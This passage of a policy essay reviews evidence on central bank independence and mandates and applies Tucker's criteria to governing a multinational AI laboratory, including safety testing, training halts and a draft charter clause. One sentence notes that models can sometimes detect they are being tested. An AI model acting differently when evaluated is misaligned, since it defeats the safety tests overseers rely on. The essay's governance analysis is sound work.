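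Robin Bade and Michael Parkin scored the independence of twelve central banks and examined inflation in their countries from 1955 to 1983. Only Germany and Switzerland received the top score for control over policy, and their average inflation was less than half that of the other ten countries. Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini extended the comparison to eighteen countries from 1950 to 1989. In the 1970s and 1980s, their measures of independence accounted for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the differences in inflation between countries.

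Alesina and Summers (1993), in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, found that among sixteen rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, but independence made little difference to growth or unemployment. This fits the theory, in which a promise of low inflation does not reduce average output if people believe it. But Alesina and Summers relied on scatter diagrams and did not adjust for other differences between the countries.

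Cukierman and colleagues had more data, covering 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They scored sixteen features of each central bank's charter and combined the scores into an index from 0 to 1. In the industrial countries, an increase in the index as large as the gap between Britain (0.27) and Germany (0.69) was associated with inflation two to three percentage points lower. In the developing countries, how often governments replaced the bank's governor helped explain inflation, but the legal index did not.

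In the industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the whole effect of the legal index. The rules on appointing and dismissing the governor, on who makes policy and on the bank's objectives made no significant difference. These rules may still matter, since the industrial sample was small and the scores for these rules tended to rise and fall together, but these studies provide little evidence about them. That should worry anyone who wants to copy a central bank's charter for an AI laboratory, which has no real equivalent of a ban on lending to the government.

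Later findings have been mixed. Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 1997 that the link disappeared once he controlled for other economic conditions. De Haan and Eijffinger cite a statistical review by Jeroen Klomp and de Haan that covered many studies and still found an effect after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. In another paper, however, Klomp and de Haan found a significant effect in only a minority of the countries they examined.

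Many parliaments made central banks more independent without waiting for economists to agree. Romelli (2024), in *New data and recent trends in central bank independence*, read the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023 and found 370 reforms that changed a bank's legal independence, of which 279 increased it and 91 reduced it. The reforms peaked in 1998, the year before the euro was introduced. By 2023 the average central bank in a low-income country had about as much legal independence as one in a rich country.

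In *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, Jung, Romelli and Farvaque (2025) used these data to test whether the reforms had worked. They measured how much faster the money supply grew than the economy, and how closely inflation matched the targets that banks had announced. A government may reform its central bank because inflation is already falling, which would make the reform look more effective than it was. They therefore used only the part of each country's reform that they could predict from reforms in neighbouring countries. This helps, but neighbouring countries may also have brought inflation down together for other reasons.

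After a reform, money growth slowed and credibility improved over about ten years. Jung and colleagues estimate that a rise of one percentage point in the index cuts excess money growth by 21 percent after a decade. That effect seems too large for such a small legal change, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

The effects were significant in democracies but not in autocracies. Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to accountability, since policy in a democracy is more transparent and the bank has to answer for it in public. Robert Mugabe in Zimbabwe and Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela put pressure on their central banks, and hyperinflation followed. The effects on money growth were strongest in countries with high public debt, where politicians have the most to gain from printing money.

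Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work*, found that central bank reform reduced inflation mainly in countries where politicians faced moderate constraints. It had little effect elsewhere, probably because politicians with few constraints can ignore a new law, while heavily constrained ones were already behaving well. They also described a "seesaw effect", in which politicians who lose one means of control look for another. For example, a government that can no longer give the bank orders may appoint a friendly governor.

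Many of the reforms did not last. Jung and colleagues counted 76 countries that had reduced their central bank's legal independence at some point, including 15 with large reversals. Researchers disagree about the recent trend. *Central bank independence* (Eijffinger and de Haan, 2026) reports that Romelli's data contain 35 increases and only 7 decreases after 2016. It also cites Ana Carolina Garriga's *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (2025), which found large differences within and between regions and numerous reductions over the past two decades. Lawmakers have often taken independence back, which weakens the promise but also suggests that most central banks have not escaped control.

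### Two objections: interest groups and paper rules

The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a powerful financial sector could explain why countries with independent central banks also tend to have low inflation, since inflation hurts banks and other lenders. If he is right, a country without such a lobby would gain little by copying the Bundesbank's statute. But Berger and de Haan (1997), in *A State Within the State*, report that when de Haan and a colleague repeated Posen's test with several indexes of independence, the measures of financial opposition to inflation explained only one of the indexes.

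James Forder objected that statutes don't show how anyone behaves. In theory, inflation will be low if the central bank actually decides policy and dislikes inflation, but a government may get its way regardless of the law. Some of the scores for legal independence support him. In the 1980s Japan had one of the lowest scores among rich countries but inflation of only 2.5 percent, which Cukierman and colleagues attributed to a finance ministry that disliked inflation and had strong influence over the bank. Greece scored higher than the United States on the same index, but its inflation averaged 20 percent.

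Cukierman and colleagues anticipated this problem and tried to measure practice as well. They sent a questionnaire to specialists in 23 countries and counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. Both measures predicted inflation better than the statutes did. But the specialists may have been more likely to call a bank independent if they knew that inflation was low, and high inflation can itself lead to a governor's removal. In a test across decades, frequent changes of governor predicted higher inflation later, but high inflation also predicted more changes. Using newer data, Jung and colleagues found no significant link between governor turnover and money growth.

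Berger, de Haan and Eijffinger (2001), in *Central Bank Independence*, reviewed the challenges and judged the link between independence and low inflation "quite robust". That seems fair for rich democracies, although it remains uncertain how large the effect is and which clauses produce it. Posen's argument is still useful for drafting an AI project's charter, even if it doesn't fully explain inflation. Central banks have lenders and savers who will complain when a government interferes. An independent safety tester at an AI laboratory would need supporters too, and it is not obvious who they would be.

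### Tucker's seven criteria

Most public tasks involve some promise that a government might later want to break, so time inconsistency alone would justify far too many independent agencies. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker set seven conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reproduces. He would give a task to an independent agency only after wide public debate and only if it meets all of them:

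1. Lawmakers can specify the goal.
2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost.
3. The government has trouble making a believable commitment to a settled policy.
4. There are good grounds to expect the agency's tools to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
5. The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses or about society's values, and its decisions will not shift political power.
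6. The legislature is able to oversee both the agency and the policy it carries out.
7. Society can give the agency's leaders enough prestige that they will stick to the goal to protect their reputations.

Expertise appears only in the fourth condition, where it means experts outside the agency. Tucker accepts that monetary policy needs specialists, but so do defence and public health, where specialists advise and ministers decide. Independence adds something only where the minister's freedom to ignore the advice is the problem. One objection is that a minister who can't understand the advice has only nominal control, which is a serious worry with advanced AI. But taking away the minister's formal power would make this worse, while a second group of experts would help.

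Real agencies rarely fit the conditions perfectly. Money and Banking considers the case for the Federal Reserve's independence compelling but notes that Congress gave it several goals without ranking them. The site concludes that the Securities and Exchange Commission had less need for independence because it spent most of its history enforcing the law, a task with no serious commitment problem. Tucker thinks Congress delegated too much to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lending to households, because consumer protection is so politically contested.

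The economist Joseph Stiglitz, whom de Haan and Eijffinger quote, argues that even central banks fail the fifth condition. In his view, no monetary policy is best for everyone, so putting people from the financial world in charge of monetary policy favours that world's interests. Tucker's condition is looser, since it excludes only big choices about distribution, but these are hard to separate from other decisions. Since the 2008 financial crisis, American law has required the Treasury secretary to approve the Federal Reserve's emergency lending, partly because choosing which firms to save is a political decision.

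### Anthropic's promise to pause

An AI company has already made a promise of the kind that Kydland and Prescott studied. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment was largely unilateral, so it was supposed to hold even if competitors carried on. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

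Anthropic's main reason, given in the third version of the policy, was that if one careful developer paused while others with weaker safeguards kept going and set the pace of development, the world could become less safe. Anthropic also argued that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous.

Parts of this fit the theory well. While dangerous models are years away, a promise to pause is easy to make and reassures staff, customers and governments. It becomes hard to keep once a pause would mean losing customers and investors to competitors. A company free to rewrite its own policy will then be tempted to do so, and outsiders who foresee this will not rely on the promise.

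But in a pure case of time inconsistency only the date changes, and Anthropic says that the world changed too. It had hoped competitors and governments would follow its example, and on the whole they did not. Breaking a promise for that reason may be sensible, and the problem is one of competition as well as credibility. An independent board with the power to stop Anthropic's training could have kept the promise, but it could not have stopped any other company. An independent power to halt training could make a joint AI project's promise believable if most frontier development takes place inside the project. If seven countries run one laboratory among many, their ministers will hear the same argument for breaking the promise, that others have not followed their example.

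A joint project does have another reason to delegate, because its members don't fully trust each other. De Haan and Eijffinger describe research by the political scientist William Bernhard, who found that governments tend to choose an independent central bank when coalition partners could credibly threaten to walk out. Each partner would rather a neutral body decided than a rival's minister. Member states of an AI project would be in much the same position, especially if one of them hosted the computers.

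### Which tasks of a joint AI project qualify

The tasks of a joint AI project differ so much that it makes little sense to ask whether the project as a whole should be independent. The table applies Tucker's conditions to four of these tasks. The entries are judgements, and some would change if the project were designed differently.

| Condition | Running safety tests | Halting a training run | Choosing a model's values | Sharing out benefits |
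|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Yes, for named dangers | Yes, if members set thresholds | No | Only after members agree a formula |
| Stable preferences | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Commitment problem | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Working tools and outside experts | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| No big choices on distribution, values or power | Yes | Only for short halts | No | No |
| Overseers able to monitor | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
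| Prestige for keeping to the goal | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

**Safety tests** come closest to qualifying. Almost everyone in every member state would agree that a model should not help a stranger make a biological weapon, and an election is unlikely to change that. Members can write down the dangers they want the testers to look for. There is also a clear commitment problem, because every government wants honest tests before training starts but will want the model to pass once it has spent billions and wants to announce a success.

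Testers can measure fairly well whether a model can do something dangerous, but it is much harder to establish whether it would, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The requirement for outside experts could not be met if the project had a technical monopoly, so the members would need to keep some capable testers of their own.

**Halting a training run** has the strongest commitment problem of the four, as Anthropic's experience suggests. Members might want the decision made by an official more cautious than they are, for the same reason that Rogoff wanted a conservative central banker. But an official who cared only about safety would stop work at every ambiguous test result, just as a banker who cared only about inflation would ignore unemployment.

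Preferences are less stable here than for testing. People agree that they don't want a catastrophe but disagree about how much delay they would accept to make one slightly less likely, particularly if the same models might speed up medical research. A long halt could also shift political power, by letting a rival state take the lead or keeping the current leader ahead, which fails Tucker's fifth condition. A halt of a few weeks shifts power much less and gives governments time to read the evidence. An independent board could therefore be allowed to impose a short halt when a model crosses a threshold the members have set, while any longer halt would need the members' vote.

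Such a board would be hard to monitor, because if it halts a run and nothing bad happens, nobody can easily tell whether it prevented a disaster or wasted a month. Money and Banking describes a similar problem with the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability. Congress never said how rare it wants crises to be, much of the evidence is confidential information about particular banks, and officials have to negotiate with foreign regulators behind closed doors. All three problems would arise in a multinational AI laboratory, though its members could at least reduce the first by stating how much risk they will accept.

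**Choosing the values a model follows** is a poor candidate for independence. If the charter required an independent board to give the project's models "good values", the board would have to decide what a model says about abortion or a disputed border, and whether it should help a citizen organise a protest that the government has banned. Member states disagree about these questions, and so do voters within each state. If hundreds of millions of people used the models, the board's decisions could affect who wins elections. Engineers know a lot about how to train a model to follow a set of values, but that gives them no special authority to choose the values.

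Political control is also risky, because a majority of governments could write values that favour whoever is in office. That is a reason to require a very large majority, publish the text and perhaps rule out some instructions in the charter, but not to hand the choice to unelected staff. The narrower task of testing whether the models follow the agreed text could still be independent. A government that had secretly ordered an exception would have good reason to want that testing stopped.

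**Sharing out benefits** involves a commitment problem, but that alone is not enough reason to make the task independent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a closely similar problem with taxes. A government promises low taxes on savings, but once people have saved, it can tax those savings heavily without discouraging the saving that has already happened. People foresee this and don't save. In a joint project, the partners put in money and computing power at the start. Once the models exist, the host country would be tempted to keep most of the gains, and partners who expected that would contribute little.

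The promise to share the gains therefore needs protection, but an independent board should not decide who gets what. That is a choice about distribution, much like tax policy, which democracies leave to elected politicians even when they have independent central banks. Kydland and Prescott's original remedy, a fixed rule, works better here. The members can agree on a formula before anyone knows how large the gains will be, write it into the treaty, and have independent accountants calculate each member's share. A formula would be too rigid for interest rates, which have to respond to economic news, but shares in a joint venture can stay fixed for years.

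Building the models, the project's biggest task, doesn't need this kind of independence, so it is not in the table. The engineers need freedom from interference in technical details, which a minister can grant while keeping the right to take it back. Tucker would let one agency combine several missions only if they are intrinsically connected, each meets all his conditions, and combining them produces materially better results. Even then, he would give each mission its own decision-making body. A charter that declared the whole laboratory independent would break Tucker's rule on combining missions, and would protect the people building the models, as well as those testing them, from their overseers.

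## Writing a mandate that limits the body

Once governments have decided which tasks to make independent, they have to write the *mandate*, which consists of the goal a charter sets for a body and the limits on what the body may do to reach it. Overseers need a clear goal to show that the body has failed and limits to show that it has exceeded its authority.

### Freedom over goals and freedom over means

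In 1994 Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, split independence into two parts. A central bank has *goal independence* if it can choose its own final objectives, for example by deciding that steady output matters more than steady prices. It has *instrument independence* if it can choose how to pursue an objective that others have set, for example by deciding the level of interest rates. A bank required by law to make the money supply grow at a set rate would have neither.

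Debelle and Fischer compared inflation in seventeen industrialised countries with the wording of their central bank laws. If a law named monetary stability as a goal, they took this as a rough sign that the bank could not choose its own goals. Inflation was lower under such laws, and also where the bank controlled its instruments. They concluded that politicians should set the goal and leave the means to the bank.

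Their data support that conclusion only weakly, because seventeen countries are too few to separate the two effects. On its own, a stability goal was associated with inflation 4.3 percentage points lower. Once the regression also included control over instruments, the difference fell to 2.3 points with a standard error of 1.6, so it could be due to chance. The measure of instrument independence also counted the right to refuse loans to the government, the same limit that explained the whole effect in rich countries in the study by Cukierman and colleagues. Still, Debelle reported in a 2017 speech, *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*, that Ed Balls and his co-authors added twenty years of data and again found lower inflation where central banks controlled their instruments. None of this evidence supports letting a central bank choose its own goals.

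The democratic argument for the split is probably stronger than the statistical one. Mishkin, a former Federal Reserve governor, argued (2018) that a central bank in a democracy should not set its own goals if that can be avoided. Choosing how much unemployment to accept in exchange for lower inflation means choosing who is made worse off, and voters can't remove central bankers who choose badly. By the same reasoning, the engineers in an AI laboratory could decide how to train a model, but not how much risk of a catastrophe to accept in exchange for speed.

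### Four ways to write a mandate

West Germany's parliament ranked the duties of its central bank. According to Country Studies' *The Bundesbank*, the 1957 law made preserving the value of the currency the bank's main task, which was clearly intended to override its second task of supporting the government's general economic policy. If ministers wanted lower interest rates to create jobs, the bank could refuse on the ground that stable prices came first.

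The law also limited the bank's means with a closed list of transactions, in sections 19 to 25. In the Bundesbank's translation of the text as amended in 1997, section 19 lets it lend to commercial banks for up to three months against certain kinds of collateral. Under section 20, it can run accounts for the government but can lend to it only within a single day. Section 21 lets it buy and sell bonds at market prices, but only to regulate the money market. Section 22 lets it hold deposits for companies and private citizens, but not lend to them. Sections 23 and 24 cover minor technical matters. Under section 25, the bank should do other business only to complete the permitted transactions or for its own operations and staff, such as buying an office building.

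The list has two weaknesses. Section 21 ends with "other debt securities specified by the Bank", so the bank itself could add to that part of the list. The list also sets no limit on how much the bank may buy.

The US Congress took a looser approach in 1977, when it gave the Federal Reserve the goals of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. It did not rank the goals or attach numbers to them. Debelle and Fischer therefore counted the Fed as having considerable goal independence, although no clause grants it. Without a vote in Congress, the Fed's own committee decided in 2012 that stable prices meant 2 percent inflation, decided in 2020 to let inflation run above 2 percent for a while after periods below it, and dropped that idea in 2025.

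New Zealand's law of 1989 made price stability the goal and had the finance minister and the central bank governor set the inflation target in a published agreement. The first agreement, in 1990, aimed for inflation between 0 and 2 percent, with allowances for shocks such as a jump in oil prices. The governor could choose how to reach the target and could lose the job for missing it. Later governments widened the range to 0 to 3 percent in 1996 and narrowed it to 1 to 3 percent in 2002. They added an employment goal in 2018 and removed it in 2023. The goal changed about as often as the Fed's did, but in New Zealand elected politicians publicly took part in changing it.

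Public authorities usually get a broad power to build and no measurable goal. The compact that created the Port Authority lets it buy, build or operate "any terminal or transportation facility" in its district. Statutes creating such authorities often add a power to do whatever is necessary or convenient to carry out their other powers. A builder needs some latitude, because nobody can foresee every access road. But an authority whose task is to build bridges can always find another one to build, as Triborough did, whereas outsiders can tell when a central bank misses an inflation target.

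A single ranked goal also has a drawback. Debelle and Fischer estimated that in the early 1980s Germany lost output worth about 3.6 percent of GDP for each percentage point by which the Bundesbank lowered inflation, compared with 1.8 percent in the United States. They warned that an unaccountable central bank tends to fight inflation too hard, and noted that the Bundesbank, unlike the Fed, did not have to account for itself to the legislature.

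### How the Federal Reserve's work grew after 2008

By the end of 2008 the Fed had cut its short-term interest rate almost to zero, so it began to buy government bonds and mortgage securities with newly created money. This pushed up their prices and so lowered long-term interest rates. The Federal Reserve Act already let it buy such securities on the open market in any amount, so it did not have to ask Congress.

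The Fed's holdings rose from under $1 trillion to about $9 trillion by the summer of 2022, and were still about $6.8 trillion in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Fed's policy committee to weigh balance sheet issues early next year* (2026). Banks now keep far more cash at the Fed than they used to, and the Fed's method of steering short-term interest rates depends on that cash, so an emergency measure has become part of its ordinary work. The Fed has found it can't shrink its holdings much more without unsettling the money markets. To go further, it would have to change its tools, and regulators would have to let banks hold less emergency cash.

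The Fed's supervisory tasks, by contrast, grew because Congress voted for them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Fed more power over the largest banks and over other financial firms whose failure could endanger the system. The same act restricted the Fed's emergency lending. Both changes are examples of designed independence, whatever their merits, because lawmakers made them.

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, criticised both kinds of growth in a newspaper essay, *The Fed’s ‘Gain of Function’ Monetary Policy* (2025). He argued that by choosing which bonds to buy, the Fed influences which sectors receive capital, a decision he thought should be left to markets and elected officials. He also argued that bond purchases enriched people who already owned houses and shares, and that presidents and Congress came to expect the Fed to rescue them from their own poor budget decisions. On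 supervision, he objected that the Fed now regulates banks, lends to them and strongly affects their profits, and he thought this conflict of interest contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. He wanted two other agencies to take the lead in supervising banks.

Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Fed in May 2026, made a similar case in a 2025 lecture quoted in *Strong governance and new ideas central to Kevin Warsh ideology* (2026). He described a ratchet in which each intervention expands the Fed's size and scope and compels it to act more aggressively the next time.

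The Fed's defenders have a good legal answer, which is that Congress told it to pursue employment and stable prices, and it used a tool already in the statute. Debelle adds that a central bank with such a goal has to keep trying as long as anything might help, however slightly, or it undermines the case for its independence. Reuters' *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations* (2026) reports that many current Fed officials say the present system controls short-term rates very well and deny that it distorts markets. Jonathan Levin, writing in Newsday, accused Bessent of making the Fed a scapegoat for every economic failure of the past two decades.

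The critics have a stronger case that the law was badly drafted than that the Fed broke it. A power that the Fed had long used for modest purchases turned out to permit $9 trillion of them. The Fed's record on its core task also gives the critics some support. *Can Kevin Warsh Change the Federal Reserve?* (Ferguson and Hippold, 2026) points out that by September 2026 inflation had been above 2 percent for more than five and a half years.

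Bessent's remedy carries the opposite danger, because a Treasury that can approve bond purchases can also press for them, and President Trump has demanded lower interest rates throughout 2026. Bessent would allow large purchases only in true emergencies and "in coordination with the rest of the federal government". According to a Financial Times report that American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish* relays, he has also discussed borrowing elements of the Bank of England's model to tighten the Treasury's oversight. In Britain, the chancellor authorised the central bank's purchases up to a stated maximum, which rose from £50 billion in early 2009 to £895 billion in 2020. The cap made the growth visible and gave the chancellor a chance to refuse it, but in practice it restrained the bank about as weakly as Congress's debt cap restrained the TVA.

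Warsh thinks the Federal Reserve has outgrown its mandate, but even as chair he hasn't been able to shrink it quickly. In June he set up five task forces, one of them on the bond holdings, while the committee that sets interest rates reaffirmed its policy of keeping plenty of cash in the banking system. In October he said the bond task force's recommendations would probably reach the committee early in 2027.

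### West Germany: a new power at a price

In April 1966 the Bundesbank's council voted 16 to 2, with one abstention, to ask the government for the power to impose credit ceilings, which are legal limits on how fast commercial banks may increase their lending. The bank's statute did not provide for such ceilings, and the bank did not get the power. It had been trying to slow a boom since early 1964, with little effect for more than a year. Marx (2024) reconstructed the dispute from German archives in *Die Deutsche Bundesbank in der Globalsteuerung*.

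The government was willing to let the bank impose ceilings, but only after ministers had declared the economy out of balance and authorised the bank to act. Karl Blessing, the bank's president, objected in February 1967 that this would expressly limit the bank's autonomy for the first time. He also saw that each time ministers declared an imbalance, or chose not to, they would in effect announce how much inflation they could tolerate. The bank gave up its request, and parliament passed the wider economic law that June without the ceilings.

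The idea returned in the early 1970s, when officials called the government's condition the "two-key theory". By April 1973 the finance ministry and the bank agreed that the existing instruments were too weak, but they still disagreed about who should hold the second key. Helmut Schmidt, the finance minister, would not give an independent bank more power without more control. When one of the government's drafts became public in August, the smaller party in Schmidt's coalition and much of the press sided with the bank. The government quietly shelved the plan that autumn.

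The mandate stayed narrow because neither side could widen it alone. As a result, West Germany fought rising inflation without a tool that both sides thought useful. The bank's power still grew, even though its statute did not change. When fixed exchange rates ended in 1973, the bank no longer had to buy foreign currency to hold the mark's value down, and it gained much more control over the money supply. Overseers who check only for new legal powers would have missed this.

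In an AI project, a second key makes sense for powers that would enlarge the project, such as permission to train a much bigger model. But it would do harm if safety testers needed a minister's consent to report a danger, because ministers would have the same opportunity that Blessing objected to and could set the tolerable level of risk by staying silent.

### Several missions in one body

Under Tucker's rules for bodies with several missions, each mission should have its own objective, limits and decision-making committee. The separate objectives and limits are meant to prevent success at one mission from excusing failure at another. Most members of each committee should serve on no other, while a minority should sit on all of them to share information.

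The Bank of England, where Tucker was deputy governor, roughly follows this pattern. Five of the nine people who set interest rates have no seat on the committee that oversees financial stability. The Fed's seven governors are responsible for bank supervision and also hold seven of the twelve votes on interest rates. A governor who fears that higher rates would expose weak banks and the Fed's poor supervision of them has a reason to vote for lower rates.

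An AI laboratory that trained models, tested them and supplied them to governments would have a similar conflict. If one board ran all three activities, its members would have to decide whether a model they had promised to several ministers was too dangerous to deliver. Under Tucker's rules, the testers would have their own board, and most of its members would have no part in building or supplying models.

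### A mandate clause for a joint AI project

A clause that borrows the Bundesbank's structure and tries to repair its gaps might read as follows:

1. The Project shall first keep the risk that its models cause mass deaths or escape human control below the limit that the members publish. Subject to that duty, it shall develop AI for science, medicine and public services, and give all members access on equal terms.
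2. The Project may train models, up to the yearly amount of computing that the members set; test its own models; publish research that its safety board has cleared; and supply models to the members. It may do anything else only to carry out these activities, or for its own premises and staff.
3. The Project shall not build or adapt a model to select people as targets for weapons, to conduct mass surveillance, to influence an election, or to spy on one member for another. No member may ask it to do so.
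4. Only the members may add an activity to this list, by a vote of three-quarters. Each addition shall state a maximum amount and shall lapse after two years unless the members renew it by the same majority.

The first duty limits risk but does not require the laboratory to minimise it, for the same reason that Rogoff's central banker should not ignore output. So members who rank safety first still have to say how much risk they will accept, which many governments would rather not do in public.

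The second paragraph sets a ceiling because of the Fed's experience. The words "may train models", with no amount stated, would permit a training run a thousand times larger than the founders had in mind. The yearly computing time already planned for the European laboratory could be the first ceiling. The paragraph also leaves out any phrase like "other activities that the director specifies".

The bans are necessary even with a closed list, because "supply models to the members" could include supplying a member's army or secret police. The vote in the fourth paragraph can't lift the bans, so removing one would require formally amending the charter. They would be hardest to enforce against the host state, which could take the models and adapt them itself.

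If the seven states behind the European laboratory each had one vote, a three-quarters majority would require six, so two states could block a new activity but one could not. The Port Authority could carry on as before whenever its two states disagreed, whereas the two-year limit would make this project lose any power its members could not agree to renew. The drawback is that two governments could demand favours for renewing a power that everyone needs.

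Suppose hackers shut down hospitals in one member state, and its health minister asks the laboratory to run a model against them. The laboratory may supply the model, but its list of powers does not include running a cyber operation. The members could add that power, with a ceiling and an end date. If the laboratory acted before they did because the cause was good, it would be doing what critics say the Fed has done, with a weaker legal basis.

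### Precise goals and vague goals

A precise limit can go out of date. In the 1970s several central banks set targets for the growth of the money supply, until its link with inflation broke down. Debelle quotes Gerald Bouey, then governor of the Bank of Canada: "We didn't abandon monetary targets, they abandoned us." Limits on computing could fail in the same way. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. As engineers learn to get more from each calculation, a model below that line can match an older one above it, so a fixed limit will allow models as capable as those it was meant to prevent.

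A vague goal lasts longer than a precise one, but staff can stretch it. A laboratory told only to make AI "safe and beneficial" could argue for buying a chip factory, policing private companies or advising voters. Debelle describes the same weakness in central banks' goal of financial stability, since everyone agrees that 2008 was unstable but not on what counts as stable. AI safety has this problem too, because it is hard to tell what counts as "safe enough", even though a catastrophe would be easy to recognise.

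New Zealand's division of labour seems the best available compromise. The charter would state the purpose and the ranking, which should last for decades, while a published agreement would set the numbers and expire every year or so. This works less well for AI in one respect, because a laboratory with a technical monopoly would measure its own compliance, whereas New Zealand's statistics office measures inflation independently of the central bank.

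Frequent renewal also brings back time inconsistency. The members will be most tempted to loosen a limit when an expensive model is about to exceed it. One remedy is to let a simple majority tighten a limit immediately but require a three-quarters majority to loosen it, and to apply the looser limit only to training runs that have not yet begun.

A softer option is to make a formula the default and attach a consequence to departing from it. In 2017 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have triggered an audit of the Fed whenever it departed from the Taylor rule, a formula that derives the interest rate from inflation and output. The bill never became law, partly because opponents saw the audit as a way to intimidate the Fed. Such an audit would be less threatening if independent experts conducted it and the members could not use it to punish a single decision.

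### Early signs that a mandate is growing

The most obvious sign that a body is outgrowing its mandate is an emergency programme that outlives the emergency. The Fed's bond holdings show why overseers need to act quickly. Within a few years, other institutions had arranged their business around the holdings, which made them hard to reduce. If hospitals and tax offices came to depend on a model that the laboratory had supplied for a temporary purpose, withdrawing it would be just as hard. When the overseers approve each programme, they could ask how hard it would be to stop in two years, and ask again every year. If it is becoming harder to stop, that is a warning even if the programme is working well.

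Spending under the clause for premises, staff and supporting activities should stay a small and fairly steady share of the total budget. If that share doubles, the laboratory has probably started something that belongs on the main list.

A public body can use informal arrangements to do what its overseers gave it no power to do. In 1970, three years after the credit ceilings failed in parliament, the Bundesbank's council discussed asking commercial banks to accept them voluntarily. An AI laboratory with no authority to inspect private companies might likewise offer early access to its models to companies that let its staff in. Each company could refuse, but the laboratory would in effect have become a regulator.

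Overseers sometimes stretch the mandate themselves, as Bessent said of presidents and Congress. A minister who asks the laboratory for a small favour outside its mandate is unlikely to object when it later oversteps unasked. A public register of every request from a member government would expose this early and help reveal attempts at capture.

Complaints from a powerful member are a less reliable sign. In April 2025 Bessent also accused the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank of mission creep, and Central Banking's *US Treasury secretary accuses IMF and World Bank of ‘mission creep’* reports that he objected to the Fund's work on climate change and gender. But the Fund's board, which represents its member countries, had endorsed a climate strategy in 2021. A government can call an activity mission creep because the staff started it on their own, or because the other members wanted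 it and that government did not. A closed list and a record of votes would at least let the members tell which had happened.

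## Appointing and removing the leadership

The people who run the body will have to interpret its mandate, however tightly it is drafted. A government that lacks the votes to change the mandate can try to replace those people instead, which is quicker and usually attracts less attention. The rules on appointments and removals have to stop one government from filling the board with its supporters, but still let the members remove someone who shouldn't be there.

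### How many seats one government can fill

The Federal Reserve's seven governors serve for 14 years, and one term ends every second January. These *staggered terms* keep any one government from filling all the seats at once. The first vacancy comes about a year after a president's inauguration, so a president who serves four years fills two seats. A president who serves eight years fills four, which is a majority, but the fourth seat comes free only at the start of the eighth year.

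The number of seats does not affect this result. If terms last T years and a government lasts g years, the government fills a share g/T of the seats. At the Fed, where terms last 14 years, a four-year government fills 29 percent of the seats and an eight-year government fills 57 percent. To deny an eight-year government a majority, terms would have to last at least sixteen years. An AI laboratory could hardly use terms that long, because by the end of a term a director would be judging a technology that barely existed at the start.

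Governors rarely serve a full term, so presidents fill more seats than they would if everyone did. If governors stayed for seven years on average, a seat would open about once a year, which is roughly what has happened lately. Trump, in his first term, and Biden each put four new people on the board. In August 2025 Governor Adriana Kugler resigned about five months early, and Trump gave her seat to one of his economic advisers, Stephen Miran. Two governors from Trump's first term were still on the board, so one more vacancy would have given him four of the seven seats, and that same August he tried to fire another governor, Lisa Cook.

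Four governors can't set interest rates alone, because the presidents of the regional reserve banks hold five of the twelve votes. But the board must approve those bank presidents and can dismiss them, so a US president who controlled the board might eventually control their votes too.

Germany's parliament limited the government's influence over the Bundesbank by dividing the power to nominate members of the council that set interest rates. Under the Bundesbank Act as amended in 1992, the federal cabinet nominated the bank's directorate, which had up to eight members. The Bundesrat, the parliamentary chamber that represents the state governments, nominated the nine presidents of the regional central banks. A chancellor who stayed in office for sixteen years, as Helmut Kohl did, could have filled every directorate seat twice, but at any one time would have chosen at most eight of the council's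 seventeen members.

A cap on each nominator's seats can permanently prevent any one nominator from gaining a majority, which staggered terms only delay. The cap works only if the nominators are independent of each other, and for most of the 1980s Kohl's parties controlled the Bundesrat as well as the federal government. The opposition still got some seats because each state put forward its own candidate. In the 1990s the economist Roland Vaubel argued that the council loosened monetary policy before elections when the government's supporters had a majority on it. Helge Berger and Ulrich Woitek tested his claim and found little support for it.

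A drafter also has to choose nominators whom the public will accept. The president appointed only five of the 25 directors of the Second Bank of the United States, as the Supreme Court recounted in its ruling on Cook, and private shareholders chose the other twenty. That kept presidents from controlling the bank, but it helped Andrew Jackson attack it as a servant of the rich. He won re-election after vetoing the renewal of its charter.

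In a project with several member states, no single government would normally fill many seats, so the more common danger is an informal bargain between governments. EU law gives the president of the European Central Bank a single eight-year term. In 1998 France wanted the post for Jean-Claude Trichet, and it accepted the Dutch candidate, Wim Duisenberg, only after he said that he would not serve the full term. Duisenberg left in 2003 and Trichet succeeded him.

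One state can also weaken a body by blocking appointments to it. The World Trade Organization's appeals body had seven judges and needed three to hear a case, and every WTO member had to agree to each appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 only one judge was left. The appeals body still formally exists but can't decide cases.

### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

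President Biden appointed Cook in 2022, and her current term runs until 2038. The case against her concerns two loans she took out in 2021, before she joined the Fed. According to Justice Clarence Thomas's dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), she borrowed $203,000 for a property in Michigan and, two weeks later, $540,000 for one in Georgia. In each agreement she said the property would be her main home for a year. Lenders often charge less for a loan on a main home. Cook denies fraud, and by mid-October 2026 no prosecutor had charged her.

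On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of a federal housing agency, published a letter accusing her. Less than thirty minutes later, Trump demanded on social media that she resign. He sent her a dismissal letter on 25 August.

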